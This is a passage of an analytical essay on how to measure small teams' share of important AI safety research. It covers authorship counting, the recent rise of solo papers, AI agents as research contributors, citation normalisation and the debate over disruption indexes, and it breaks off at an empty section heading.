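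Dividing credit equally among authors is plainly wrong for some papers. Bai and Kaplan contributed the main ideas, most of the experiments and the first draft of *Constitutional AI*, but equal shares would give them together only 2/51 of the credit, about 4 percent. Giving all the credit to the first author is no better. In *Thought Anchors*, a coin flip decided which of the two equal contributors was listed first.

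### The return of the solo paper

As average teams grew, the share of papers by a single author fell, but that decline has now reversed. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that solo papers fell every year from 2015 to 2024, from 20.6 percent of arXiv submissions to 10.9 percent. The share rose slightly to 11.2 percent in 2025 and reached 17.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.1 percent in the same quarter of 2025.

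The share of solo papers rose in all eight of arXiv's main subject categories. Alsudais also calculated what the overall solo share would have been if each category had kept its earlier share of submissions. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, changes within categories added 2.55 percentage points to the solo share, and the changing mix of categories subtracted 0.02 points.

Solo papers rarely gain authors later, which rules out another possible explanation, that recent papers had not yet had time to gain coauthors. Of the 435,268 solo papers in an April 2022 copy of arXiv's records, only 511 had gained an author in a copy from four years later.

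Trends in the solo share may soon become harder to interpret. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Unlike a person working alone, a team can spread its papers across several members, so the limit alone could lower the solo share.

Matsui looked at a wider range of research, dividing OpenAlex's works into 26 fields. For each field, Matsui fitted one straight line to the yearly solo share in 2018–2021 and another to 2022–2025, then subtracted the first slope from the second. A positive difference means the decline slowed, stopped or reversed. Among peer-reviewed papers, the difference was positive in 23 of the 26 fields and statistically significant in 22. In 11 fields, the solo share was rising in 2022–2025.

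Engineering changed the most, followed by business and management at 1.9 percentage points a year. Mathematics, decision sciences, psychology and computer science each changed by about 1.7 points. Physics and astronomy hardly changed, and neither did chemistry. In the arts and humanities, the decline became steeper by 0.5 points a year.

The two studies agree that a reversal happened but disagree about when. Matsui dates it to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On arXiv, the solo share kept falling through 2023 and 2024, and fell more in 2024 than in 2023. If AI tools are responsible, the arXiv timing fits later, more capable systems better than the first ChatGPT.

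How much a rise in solo papers affects a study of small teams depends on the study's size threshold. Suppose 60 percent of papers with several authors have five or fewer. If the solo share of all papers rose from 11 to 17 percent, the share with five or fewer authors would rise only from 64 to 67 percent. In a study that counted only solo papers as small-team work, the small-team share would rise by more than half. If few of the extra solo papers became key results, the representation ratio would fall without established small teams becoming any less capable.

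### Whether AI replaces coauthors or favours larger teams

One view is that teams should shrink because AI systems now do the writing, coding and statistics that researchers used to need coauthors for. Another is that larger teams should benefit most, because AI makes papers easier to produce and gives an advantage to groups with money, data and expertise.

Matsui offers several pieces of evidence for replacement. The solo share recovered strongly in fields where coauthors often do computational work and weakly in fields that rely on laboratories and instruments. Individual researchers' chance of writing a solo paper, which had been falling, levelled off or rose, even among those who had published only with others for many years. After 2022, people who wrote alone stayed close to the subjects of their earlier joint papers, but their range of subjects was about 23 percent narrower than that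 of people who wrote with others. Solo papers also moved slightly toward computational topics.

This pattern is what we would expect if AI assistants were replacing collaborators, since a researcher with an assistant could continue part of an earlier joint programme alone, but it doesn't establish the cause. In engineering, the field with the largest change, a given author's chance of publishing alone barely changed, so a changing mix of authors probably explains the result there. The arXiv data also weaken the contrast between fields. The solo share in physics rose by only 0.09 points in 2025 but by about two points in early 2026, even though physicists still needed their instruments.

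An increase in solo papers also doesn't necessarily mean that people working alone are doing more good research. The recovery was largest among preprints, where low-effort AI-generated papers are easiest to post. It also appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but Matsui did not measure the papers' quality.

Zhang and colleagues tested the question on papers with at least two authors. For 144,930 articles from PLoS and Nature journals, they estimated how much of the text a language model had substantially changed. Among those published after ChatGPT's release, they matched articles showing strong signs of AI-written text to similar articles from the same journal and discipline. The articles with strong signs averaged 6.13 authors, and their matches averaged 6.39. The difference was similar in the Nature journals alone but not statistically significant.

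A gap of a quarter of an author is small, and the score can also reflect professional editing or the habits of people writing in a second language. The study leaves out solo papers, so it cannot detect a shift from two authors to one, which is where Matsui and Alsudais found the change. Its results only slightly favor replacement.

There is less direct evidence for a move to larger teams. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Hosseinioun and others that AI-related resources were moving toward larger research teams. The long rise in average team size is consistent with such a move, but it began well before generative AI. Matsui found that the rise slowed or reversed after 2022 in most fields, which counts against a general move to larger teams.

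Both views could be right about different papers. AI may let some researchers write alone instead of in pairs, while helping large laboratories run projects that need even more people. Mid-sized teams would then become less common. A threshold of five authors would show part of that change, and an average might show none of it. A study of AI safety should therefore report the shares of papers with one author, two to five, six to ten, and more than ten.

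### When AI agents do the research

The two studies of solo authorship each have one author, who had help from AI models. Alsudais used models from Anthropic and Google for writing, coding and preparing charts, and Matsui used Anthropic's models to develop the analysis code and revise the text. An author count of one therefore no longer reflects the same amount of help as it did in 2015.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had built AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved their methods without step-by-step direction. The agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

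*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that there were nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The score was the fraction of the performance gap between a weak model and a fully trained strong model that a method closed. Human researchers reached 23 percent in seven days, and the agents reached 97 percent in five. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

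The paper lists five authors, so it counts as small-team work at a threshold of five. Including the nine agents would make a team of 14. Counting by organisation would attribute the work to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported part of the research. *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, describes setting the research direction as the only meaningful role left to people in this experiment. By that standard, the five authors resemble the small core of *Constitutional AI*, with agents replacing many of the other contributors.

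Adding AI agents to the author count would be a mistake, because the number of copies is a technical choice. One agent working for 800 hours could do about as much as nine agents splitting those hours, but the nine would count as a team nine times as large. Hours of agent work, or their cost, would be a better measure. This measure belongs in a separate column from the number of human authors, since agents and people don't face the same difficulties in agreeing on a concept.

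Using agents can also increase the number of people on a project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had agents write research papers and studied the results. A core team of five ran the project, but the contribution statement lists 24 people. Seven of them helped the core team analyse the agents' logs, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions.

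Author counts will mean different things before and after the wide use of agents. Five people could direct nine agents one year and 900 the next, and their papers would list five authors both years.

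## Citations as a measure of importance

After choosing a corpus and a rule for counting authors, researchers need a way to decide which papers matter. Counting papers doesn't help with this. IAPS, a think tank, catalogued 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the person who shared the analysis on a forum called paper counts crude because they ignore quality. The usual alternative is to count citations, which are public and easy to collect for thousands of papers. But citations also depend on a paper's age, audience and number of authors, so a small-team share based on them can change even if the research hasn't.

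### From citation counts to a small-team share

The simplest method is to count a paper's citations. This favours older papers, which have had more time to be cited. ETO corrects for age by ranking papers only against others from the same year and labelling the most-cited 10% "top-cited". *Team size matters* (Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2014) instead divides each paper's citations by the average for its specialty and year, so a score of 2 means twice the average.

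Six invented papers show how much the choice matters. They come from a larger corpus in which papers from 2019 average 100 citations and papers from 2024 average 10. To reach the top tenth for its year, a 2019 paper needs 300 citations and a 2024 paper needs 30.

| Paper | Year | Authors | Citations | Citations divided by average | Top tenth of its year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2019 | 2 | 400 | 4.0 | Yes |
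| B | 2019 | 4 | 60 | 0.6 | No |
| C | 2019 | 20 | 900 | 9.0 | Yes |
| D | 2024 | 3 | 50 | 5.0 | Yes |
| E | 2024 | 8 | 20 | 2.0 | No |
| F | 2024 | 12 | 25 | 2.5 | No |

With a threshold of five authors, A, B and D are small-team papers.

| Method | Small teams | All teams | Small-team share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Raw citations | 510 | 1,455 | 35% |
| Citations divided by average | 9.6 | 23.1 | 42% |
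| Top-tenth papers | 2 | 3 | 67% |

Small teams wrote half of the papers and about 65% of the top-tenth papers, which gives a representation ratio of 1.3. They received about 35% of raw citations, for a ratio of 0.7. Small teams therefore produce more than their share of the important work by the first measure and less by the second.

Paper C causes most of the disagreement because it has 62 percent of all the citations but counts as one paper under ETO's rule, just as paper D does. *Why are co-authored academic articles more cited* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) uses a compromise, taking the logarithm of one plus each paper's citations before dividing by the average. C has 15 times as many citations as B, but its value on this scale is only about 1.7 times as large.

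ETO's rule best suits measuring the small-team share because it produces a list of key results, but it counts a breakthrough the same as a paper that barely qualified. A study could also report the share for the top 1 percent where there are enough papers.

Fractional counting, which splits a paper's citations among its authors, changes the totals for organisations but not the share by team size. A study that used only citations per author would get a very different answer. In the example, small teams would have 82 percent of the total, because a paper with 20 authors would need ten times as many citations as a paper with two authors to count equally.

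### Citation figures for AI safety

ETO found that the average safety article from 2018–2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In its previous release, the averages were 33 and 16. These figures don't show whether small teams did well, because ETO doesn't break them down by number of authors. Safety articles might have more citations because of their subject, where their authors work, or a few famous articles.

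A few articles account for most of the citations. In ETO's newest figures, articles with an American author average 48.1 citations. The 14 percent of these that are top-cited average 235.3 and account for about two-thirds of all citations to American articles. An average for small teams would depend just as heavily on a few papers.

The American share of top-cited safety articles was 58 percent in ETO's first release, 44 percent in the second and 30 percent in the newest. The American share of all safety articles fell from 40 to 30 to 21 percent. Dividing the first share by the second gives ratios of 1.45, 1.47 and 1.43, so the ratio hardly changed even though the top-cited share nearly halved. A representation ratio for small teams could be equally stable, as long as changes in the data affect top-cited and ordinary papers alike.

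Strauss and colleagues came closer to the question of who produces influential safety research, though they compared companies with universities. They divided both citations and paper counts by authorship. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. When they counted papers instead, most of the companies' lead disappeared, and only Google DeepMind was still ahead of every university.

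In their figures for all generative AI research, the five companies produced 30 percent of the papers but received 60 percent of the citations, an average of 78 per paper against 22 for the universities. After adjustment for subject, a company paper also had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent.

A company's citation total doesn't show whether large or small teams did the work. The debate paper, for example, came from OpenAI but has only three authors. Strauss and colleagues also warn that citation totals don't account for originality, since universities often establish the concepts that companies then develop. A single missing paper can also change a total substantially. Their data lacked a count for the OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

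### Famous early papers by small teams

The best-known papers in AI safety seem to support the hypothesis that small teams do best in young areas. Toner and Acharya listed the most-cited papers in their clusters for robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

In robustness, the two most cited papers are "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2014), with seven authors, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015), with three. The first showed that changes too small for people to see could make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. The second, which had more than 6,000 citations, offered an explanation. In interpretability, a 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus on seeing what happens inside image-recognition networks had more than twice as many citations as the next most cited paper.

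The three leading works in reward learning are older. One is a four-author review from 2009 of how robots learn from demonstrations. The others are two-author papers from 2000 and 2004 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers the goal behind it.

Five of these six papers have five or fewer authors, but most of them are also among the earliest in their areas. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014 and began to grow quickly only around 2017. Anyone who later wrote about adversarial examples had an obvious reason to cite the papers that introduced the topic, regardless of who wrote those papers.

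These papers could be famous because small teams are good at opening new areas, or because the first papers in an area collect citations for many years and teams were generally smaller when those papers came out. A list of famous papers is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require comparing small and large teams that published in the same area in the same year, including teams whose papers attracted little notice.

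Ranking papers within each publication year makes this comparison, but young areas have too few papers for it. The conference corpus has nine safety papers from 2019, so the top tenth for that year is a single paper and the small-team share can only be 0 or 100 percent. For 2024 it has 370 papers, and the top tenth is 37. In *Percentage of Documents in the Top 1%*, Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, advises using its top-1-percent measure only with large datasets. Pooling several early years would give more papers, but it would again give older papers an advantage.

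Reward learning may be the best area to try. Toner and Acharya found that it grew more gradually than the other two areas and had more papers in its early years. A study should leave out reviews, such as the one from 2009, because they usually attract more citations than original research.

### Why papers by large teams get more citations

Papers with more authors usually get more citations. This could be because larger teams write better papers, in which case the extra citations fairly reflect their quality. But if larger teams are cited more simply because they know more people, citation counts will understate small teams' share of important work.

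Thelwall and colleagues compared the number of authors with quality scores and citations for 122,331 journal articles that British academics had submitted to a national assessment. Experts had read each article and rated its quality from one to four stars. In the health, life and physical sciences, articles with more authors tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. In mathematics and computer science, the relationship was positive but very weak. But citations rose with the number of authors in all 34 fields of the assessment.

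If AI safety resembles computer science, quality may explain little of large teams' citation advantage. The rest could come from the authors' personal networks or from large teams choosing subjects that attract more citations. This evidence is limited because the academics had submitted only their best work, which probably weakened the correlations with quality, and because the articles all came from journals, while much AI research appears at conferences. A study of AI safety could have experts score a sample of small-team and large-team papers with similar citation counts. If the small-team papers scored higher, citations would be understating their importance.

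Papers by smaller teams are also more likely to have no citations. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), 39.0 percent of solo papers had none, compared with 14.5 percent of papers with ten or more authors. Some studies exclude uncited papers from the start. In these data, that would lower the solo share of all papers from 22 to 18 percent and so raise the representation ratio of solo authors. At a threshold of five authors, the share would fall less, from 81 to 79 percent. Keeping uncited papers in the denominator avoids this problem.

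Self-citation is the easiest part of the advantage to remove. If 20 authors each cite their joint paper once in later work, it gains 20 citations, while a solo author's paper gains one. Larivière and colleagues measured the effect by calculating impact with and without self-citations. In the social sciences and humanities, including self-citations raised the impact of a paper with 25 authors by about 20 percent. The gain was much smaller in the natural and medical sciences, where only papers with at least five authors benefited. Even without self-citations, impact rose with the number of authors up to about 45, which agrees with the 2007 study of team papers.

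Self-citations are also common at the top of the citation rankings, where key results come from. *Self-Citations in Academic Excellence* (2025) found that among the most-cited 1 percent of papers with Indian affiliations, those with larger teams generally had more self-citations, though this varied a lot.

Removing self-citations from a paper's citation count doesn't undo all of their effects. *Self-citation as an impact-reinforcing mechanism in the science system* (2008) concluded that they also advertise a research group's work and so bring in citations from outsiders, which stay in the count. Citations from colleagues at the same laboratory who didn't co-write the paper also stay, because they don't count as self-citations, and a large laboratory has many such colleagues.

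An author's fame has a similar effect on citations. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 benchmarks, or standard tests, for the safety of language models. Benchmarks by prominent authors had more citations relative to their age, as did benchmarks whose code ran without changes. Scores on standard measures of code quality had no detectable relationship with citations. Citations therefore partly reflected usefulness, since working code saves other researchers time, and partly the authors' reputations. A study could reduce the effect of reputation by comparing teams whose members were equally prominent before publication. But researchers often become prominent by doing good work, so this could also remove some differences in quality.

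### Recent papers, forum posts and criticism

Papers from the last year or two have had little time to collect citations. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact*, followed 293,538 Italian publications from 2010–2012 for 11 years. Citations in the year of publication correlated weakly (0.39) with citations after 11 years. When early citations were counted two years later, the correlation was 0.72.

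The usual correction is a fixed citation window, which counts only the citations from, say, the first two years after each paper appears. This gives every paper the same amount of time to collect citations, but it excludes the newest papers, which are a large part of the AI safety field. A two-year window also measures early attention, and with a correlation of 0.72, many papers could still become influential later.

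Counting citations over a short window may slightly understate the importance of small teams relative to large ones. In models by Abramo and colleagues that allowed for features such as journal and length, papers with more authors ended up with slightly fewer long-term citations than other papers with the same two-year count.

When a catalogue omits a forum post, it usually omits the citations in that post too, so the data doesn't show when one omitted post builds on another. Someone could collect the links between posts and search papers' reference lists for mentions of them. But linking to a post takes less effort than citing a paper, so link counts aren't comparable to citation counts.

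Ranking posts separately avoids comparing them with papers, but researchers must then decide how many posts count as key results. If small teams wrote 12 of 30 key papers, their share is 40 percent. If they also wrote all the key posts, adding three posts raises their share to 45 percent, and adding ten raises it to 55 percent. A study that includes posts should therefore add the same proportion of them in every period and also report the share without them.

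A citation can be a criticism. A proposed defence against adversarial examples might collect hundreds of citations from researchers who broke it. Authors include other citations only because readers expect to see a famous name. Someone could read the sentences around a sample of citations to separate real use from criticism and routine mentions. They would need the full text of the citing papers, and they would still have to decide how to count the criticism, because a wrong idea that many people worked to refute may have been important to the field.

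### How growth changes the measure

According to Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, routine citations become more common as a field grows. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when a field publishes more papers than anyone can read, readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. Authors respond by citing those papers as "intellectual badges" that show where their own work belongs. New ideas also compete for attention, and few spread through the whole field.

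In electrical and electronic engineering, citations became much more concentrated as the field grew.

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% |

The list of leading papers also changes less in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The predicted correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer each year.

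AI safety, as ETO defines it, averaged roughly 9,000 papers a year in 2019–2024, so it is approaching the smallest field size in the engineering figures. Growth could then raise or lower the measured small-team share, depending on how a study counts.

If the study adds up all the citations made in a given year, growth in the field favors the teams that wrote the established papers. Suppose small teams wrote every paper in the top 1 percent when the field was young. If AI safety followed the pattern in engineering and grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of new citations going to those old papers alone would rise from 8.6 to 16.7 percent. The small-team share could therefore rise even if small teams had stopped producing anything important.

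Ranking papers within their publication year removes this effect, because it compares new papers only with each other. But growth also changes how new papers become highly cited. Among papers published in 1980 that reached the top 0.1 percent of their field, the median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. A paper that spreads slowly from reader to reader over a decade has little chance of reaching the top in a large field. Chu and Evans didn't compare teams of different sizes, but a quick rise probably favours authors who already have a large audience. The small-team share could then fall even if small teams' ideas were as good as before.

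Correcting for this requires separating a field's size from its age, which Chu and Evans tried to do in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. After controlling for calendar year, they found that a tenfold increase in the number of papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to papers in the top 0.1 percent. Newcomers with different citation habits therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

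Chu and Evans concede that they cannot directly rule out another explanation. A young field may try many approaches until it settles on a productive set of papers, which then attracts more researchers and makes the field grow. This is close to Kuhn's account of how a field acquires a paradigm. In that case, citations would concentrate because researchers had come to agree, rather than because they had too much to read.

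Comparing areas of AI safety that grew at different speeds could help tell these explanations apart. Robustness grew suddenly and reward learning more steadily, so if size matters most, citations should have become concentrated faster in robustness. But two areas are too few to settle the question, and they also differ in their methods and links to other fields.

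## Disruption scores and the dispute over small teams

A citation count shows how much attention a paper received, but not whether the paper opened a new direction or extended an old one. The difference matters because small teams are supposed to have their advantage while researchers are still looking for a field's concepts. Researchers often use the disruption index to tell the two kinds of paper apart. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017 to study patents. A paper scores highly if later work cites it but not the earlier work it built on.

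One group of researchers has used the index to argue that small teams are more disruptive than large ones, and another has used a revised index to argue the opposite. The two groups still disagreed in October 2026.

### Scoring a small citation network

The index compares three numbers. *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper being scored but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper itself. The score is

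*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

A paper's disruption score is 1 if every later paper in the count cites it without its references, and −1 if every one cites it together with its references. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and papers with negative scores developmental.

Suppose paper X cites only one earlier paper, Y, and ten later papers cite X, Y or both. Five cite X but not Y (*F*), two cite both (*B*) and three cite Y but not X (*R*). Now suppose X had also cited Z, an older paper on methods. One of the five papers in *F* also cites Z, so it moves to *B*. Ten other papers cite Z but neither X nor Y, so they join *R*.

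| | X cites only Y | X cites Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| *F*: cite X but none of its references | 5 | 4 |
| *B*: cite X and at least one reference | 2 | 3 |
| *R*: cite a reference but not X | 3 | 13 |
| *D* | (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.30 | (4 − 3) / 20 = 0.05 |

The score falls from 0.30 to 0.05, although the same seven papers cite X for the same reasons. A longer reference list makes papers that cite X more likely to also cite one of X's references, which lowers the score. It also adds papers unrelated to X to the count, which pulls the score toward zero whether it is positive or negative. With ten more papers in *R*, a score of −0.30 would rise to −0.15.

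Real scores cluster around zero because *R* is usually far larger than *F* and *B* together. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) examined 22 million papers with at least ten citations. For the median paper, the most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. The study concluded that the index mainly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced a rival model by Pauling and Corey, scores 0.96. The Human Genome Project's paper has a similar number of citations but scores −0.017.

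Researchers have proposed many variants to reduce the influence of the references. Leibel and Bornmann describe several in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023). One variant leaves out later papers that cite fewer than five of the references, and another drops the most highly cited references. Removing *R* from the formula is simpler, but the score in the example would still fall, from 0.43 to 0.14.

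### The evidence that small teams disrupt

Wu, Wang and Evans extended the index from patents to science as a whole in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). Their data covered more than 65 million journal articles, American patents and projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For software, they counted copying another project's code as a citation. Many works had no usable citation links, so the scores cover about 27 million, roughly nine-tenths of them articles.

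Scores fell steadily as teams grew. Between one author and 50, an article's average rank on the disruption scale fell by 70 percentile points, compared with 30 for patents and 50 for software. Solo papers and five-author papers were equally likely to be among the most-cited 5 percent, so citations alone would have shown no difference between them.

About 8.6 percent of solo papers were in the top 5 percent for disruption, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. If a study counted that top 5 percent as its key results, the representation ratio would be 1.72 for solo authors and 0.28 for ten-author teams.

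Wu and colleagues checked whether something other than team size could explain the pattern. It held in every period, at every citation level, in 90 percent of disciplines, and in most journals. It also held for both review articles and original research, and for papers with and without figures, a rough proxy for experimental and theoretical work. Removing self-citations made no difference.

In the 2017 version of the study, Wu, Wang and Evans also compared papers by the same person. Each additional author was associated with a disruption score 0.00027 lower across researchers and 0.00018 lower within one researcher's own papers. About two-thirds of the difference therefore remained when the same people moved between small and large teams.

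Nine additional authors would lower the score by only about 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The percentile drops look large because so many papers score close to zero that a tiny change moves a paper past millions of others.

Wu and colleagues offered the explanation that small teams more often cited older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes, which had a ready audience. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advised science funders to act "like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, separate efforts.

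The researchers tested the index against human judgement by asking 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their own fields. The 190 nominations mostly agreed with the scores. Papers named as disruptive averaged 0.215, and those named as developmental averaged −0.011. However, the scholars first saw an example of each kind, which the researchers had chosen to illustrate the index.

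Engineering and computer science were the consistent exceptions. Wu and colleagues attributed this to their database, which covered only journals, while researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences. Even so, the best-known evidence that small teams do more disruptive work is weakest in computer science, the discipline closest to AI safety.

Lin and Wu (2023), in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, looked for the same advantage without using the index. They searched 88 million articles and found that about 0.47 percent had titles that contained the name of a scientific concept for the first time. The share rose slightly from one author to two and then fell as teams grew, but the correlation with team size was only −0.002. The direction supports the 2019 result, but team size would barely help a funder predict whether a team's next paper will introduce a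 concept.

### Controls and citation windows

Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) that the apparent advantage of small teams came from the length of reference lists. They report that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Teams also grew over this period, and larger teams tended to list more references. Comparing scores by team size without accounting for the number of references could therefore make large teams look less disruptive than they are.

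They fitted a regression to 3 million papers from 1990–2009 to compare papers with the same year, number of references and number of citations. Going from 5 to 50 references lowered the disruption score by about 0.06. Going from one author to ten raised it by about 0.01, the opposite of the 2019 finding.

The same researchers repeated the analysis on 7.8 million articles from 1995–2015 in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024). Scores again rose with team size, but the difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they described as noise. They criticised Wu and colleagues for leaving references and citations out of their regression, and for reporting percentiles, which make small differences in the score look large.

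They also tested the effect of references using articles from *PNAS*, which once let authors choose between an ordinary article and a longer online format called PNAS Plus. The two kinds of article had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the long ones averaged 57 references instead of 41. The long articles' scores were slightly closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference. The test shows that the length of a reference list affects the score even when the research is of a similar kind, but not how much of the gap between small and large teams is due to list length.

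Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the positive effect depended on counting citations for only five years. In their view, small teams' papers take longer to find an audience, so a short window misses much of their influence. They refitted the first regression to papers from 1995 to 2019 and counted citations up to 2020. The effect was positive at five years, turned negative at about ten, and stayed negative at 20 and 25.

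These windows covered papers from different years, so the change could have come from the papers instead of the extra time. To check, Lin, Li and Wu compared a five-year window with a twenty-year one for 676,831 papers, all from 2005. They got nearly the same result.

The models on both sides are also hard to interpret because they hold a paper's citation count constant, and that count, *F* + *B*, is part of the score. Larger teams tend to be cited more, so holding citations constant may remove part of the difference the models were supposed to measure.

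### Huang and Xie's one-reference index

In October 2026, Junming Huang and Yu Xie returned to the problem of references in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They used about 47 million papers from before 2020 that had at least five indexed references and at least one citation. The average score on the standard index fell steeply as reference lists grew, reached its lowest point at around 30 references and then levelled off near zero.

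To see how much of this fall was mechanical, they shuffled the links between papers while keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost exactly the same. This destroyed any real pattern of disruption, but the index still fell with the number of references, by about 85 percent as much as in the real data.

They then equalised the lengths of the reference lists, a step they call reference balancing. Solo papers tended to have the shortest lists, so they randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until every team size had the same distribution of list lengths as solo papers. When they recalculated the scores, the scores rose with team size instead of falling as they had before balancing.

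This happened with citation windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years and with no limit. So in Huang and Xie's data, waiting longer for citations did not bring back the small-team advantage once the lists were equal, which counts against Lin, Li and Wu's explanation.

But balancing also introduces bias. Deleting references raises scores mechanically, as Huang and Xie point out, and they deleted references only from papers with more than one author. Random deletion can also remove a paper's main predecessor, which a real paper with a short reference list would probably still cite. In the example, deleting Y and keeping Z would raise the score of X from 0.05 to 0.29, because the papers that cite both X and Y would now seem to cite X alone.

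Their figures also suggest that long reference lists cannot explain the small-team advantage equally well in every decade. Papers by ten or more authors had longer lists on average than solo papers in the 1950s and 1960s, and again from the 2000s, with 43.1 references against 35.8 in the 2010s. In the 1980s, however, solo papers averaged 24.7 references and papers by ten or more authors averaged 22.3. These figures don't refute the balancing test, because the solo averages can include many papers with very short lists, where the score changes fastest.

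Huang and Xie's second approach was a new measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. It compares the paper with one reference at a time. For a single reference *r*,

*D*(*r*) = (*F*(*r*) − *B*(*r*)) / (*F*(*r*) + *B*(*r*) + *R*(*r*))

where *F*(*r*) counts later papers that cite the paper but not *r*, *B*(*r*) counts those that cite both, and *R*(*r*) counts those that cite *r* but not the paper. 1D is the average of *D*(*r*) over all the references. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) had already used a similar score for single citations.

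In the example, the score of X against Y is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.30. Against Z it is (6 − 1) / 17, or 0.29, because six of the seven papers that cite X don't cite Z. The average is about 0.30, so adding Z hardly changes the result, whereas it lowered the standard index to 0.05.

Average 1D rose with team size, from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, although the rise given in the paper's supplement is only 0.019. Average 1D increased with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

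### Tests on recognised breakthroughs

Because an index can be free of one bias and still measure the wrong thing, Huang and Xie tested both indexes on six collections of papers that experts had recognised, usually long after publication. They measured how often a randomly chosen paper from a collection scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

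| Collection | Papers tested | Standard index | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The standard index did worse than chance on two collections and little better than chance on the computer science conference awards. The number of references did not consistently predict recognition, so 1D did not simply reflect that number.

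However, 1D may partly measure how often a paper is cited rather than how disruptive it is. Suppose 100 later papers cite one of a paper's references but not the paper itself. If the paper has 10 citations, its score against that reference is 10/110, or 0.09. If it has 1,000, the score is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. Famous papers have many citations, so they would tend to score highly on 1D whether or not they were disruptive. Papers by larger teams also get more citations on average, which could explain part of the rise in 1D with team size.

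Huang and Xie also compared the number of authors on Nobel-winning papers with the number on other papers from the same decade and broad area of science. The winning papers averaged 6.45 authors and the matched papers 2.22. This seems to conflict with the 2019 study, in which Wu and colleagues found that disruptive papers with three or fewer authors were nearly three times as common among Nobel-winning papers as in a comparison group from the same journals.

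Both findings can be true because a few very long author lists can raise an average. Wu and colleagues also counted only small-team papers with positive disruption scores. The median team size of the winning papers and the share with three or fewer authors would show more clearly whether the typical prize-winning team was large.

Huang and Xie caution that none of their results shows that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive. Large teams may choose different topics, have more resources or attract different people. 1D still depends on the number of references even without the mechanical penalty for long lists, and in their data average 1D rises over much of the range. They also warn that gaps in citation databases may be systematic, and that experts may recognise a paper for its influence or importance instead of its disruption.

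### The defence of the original index

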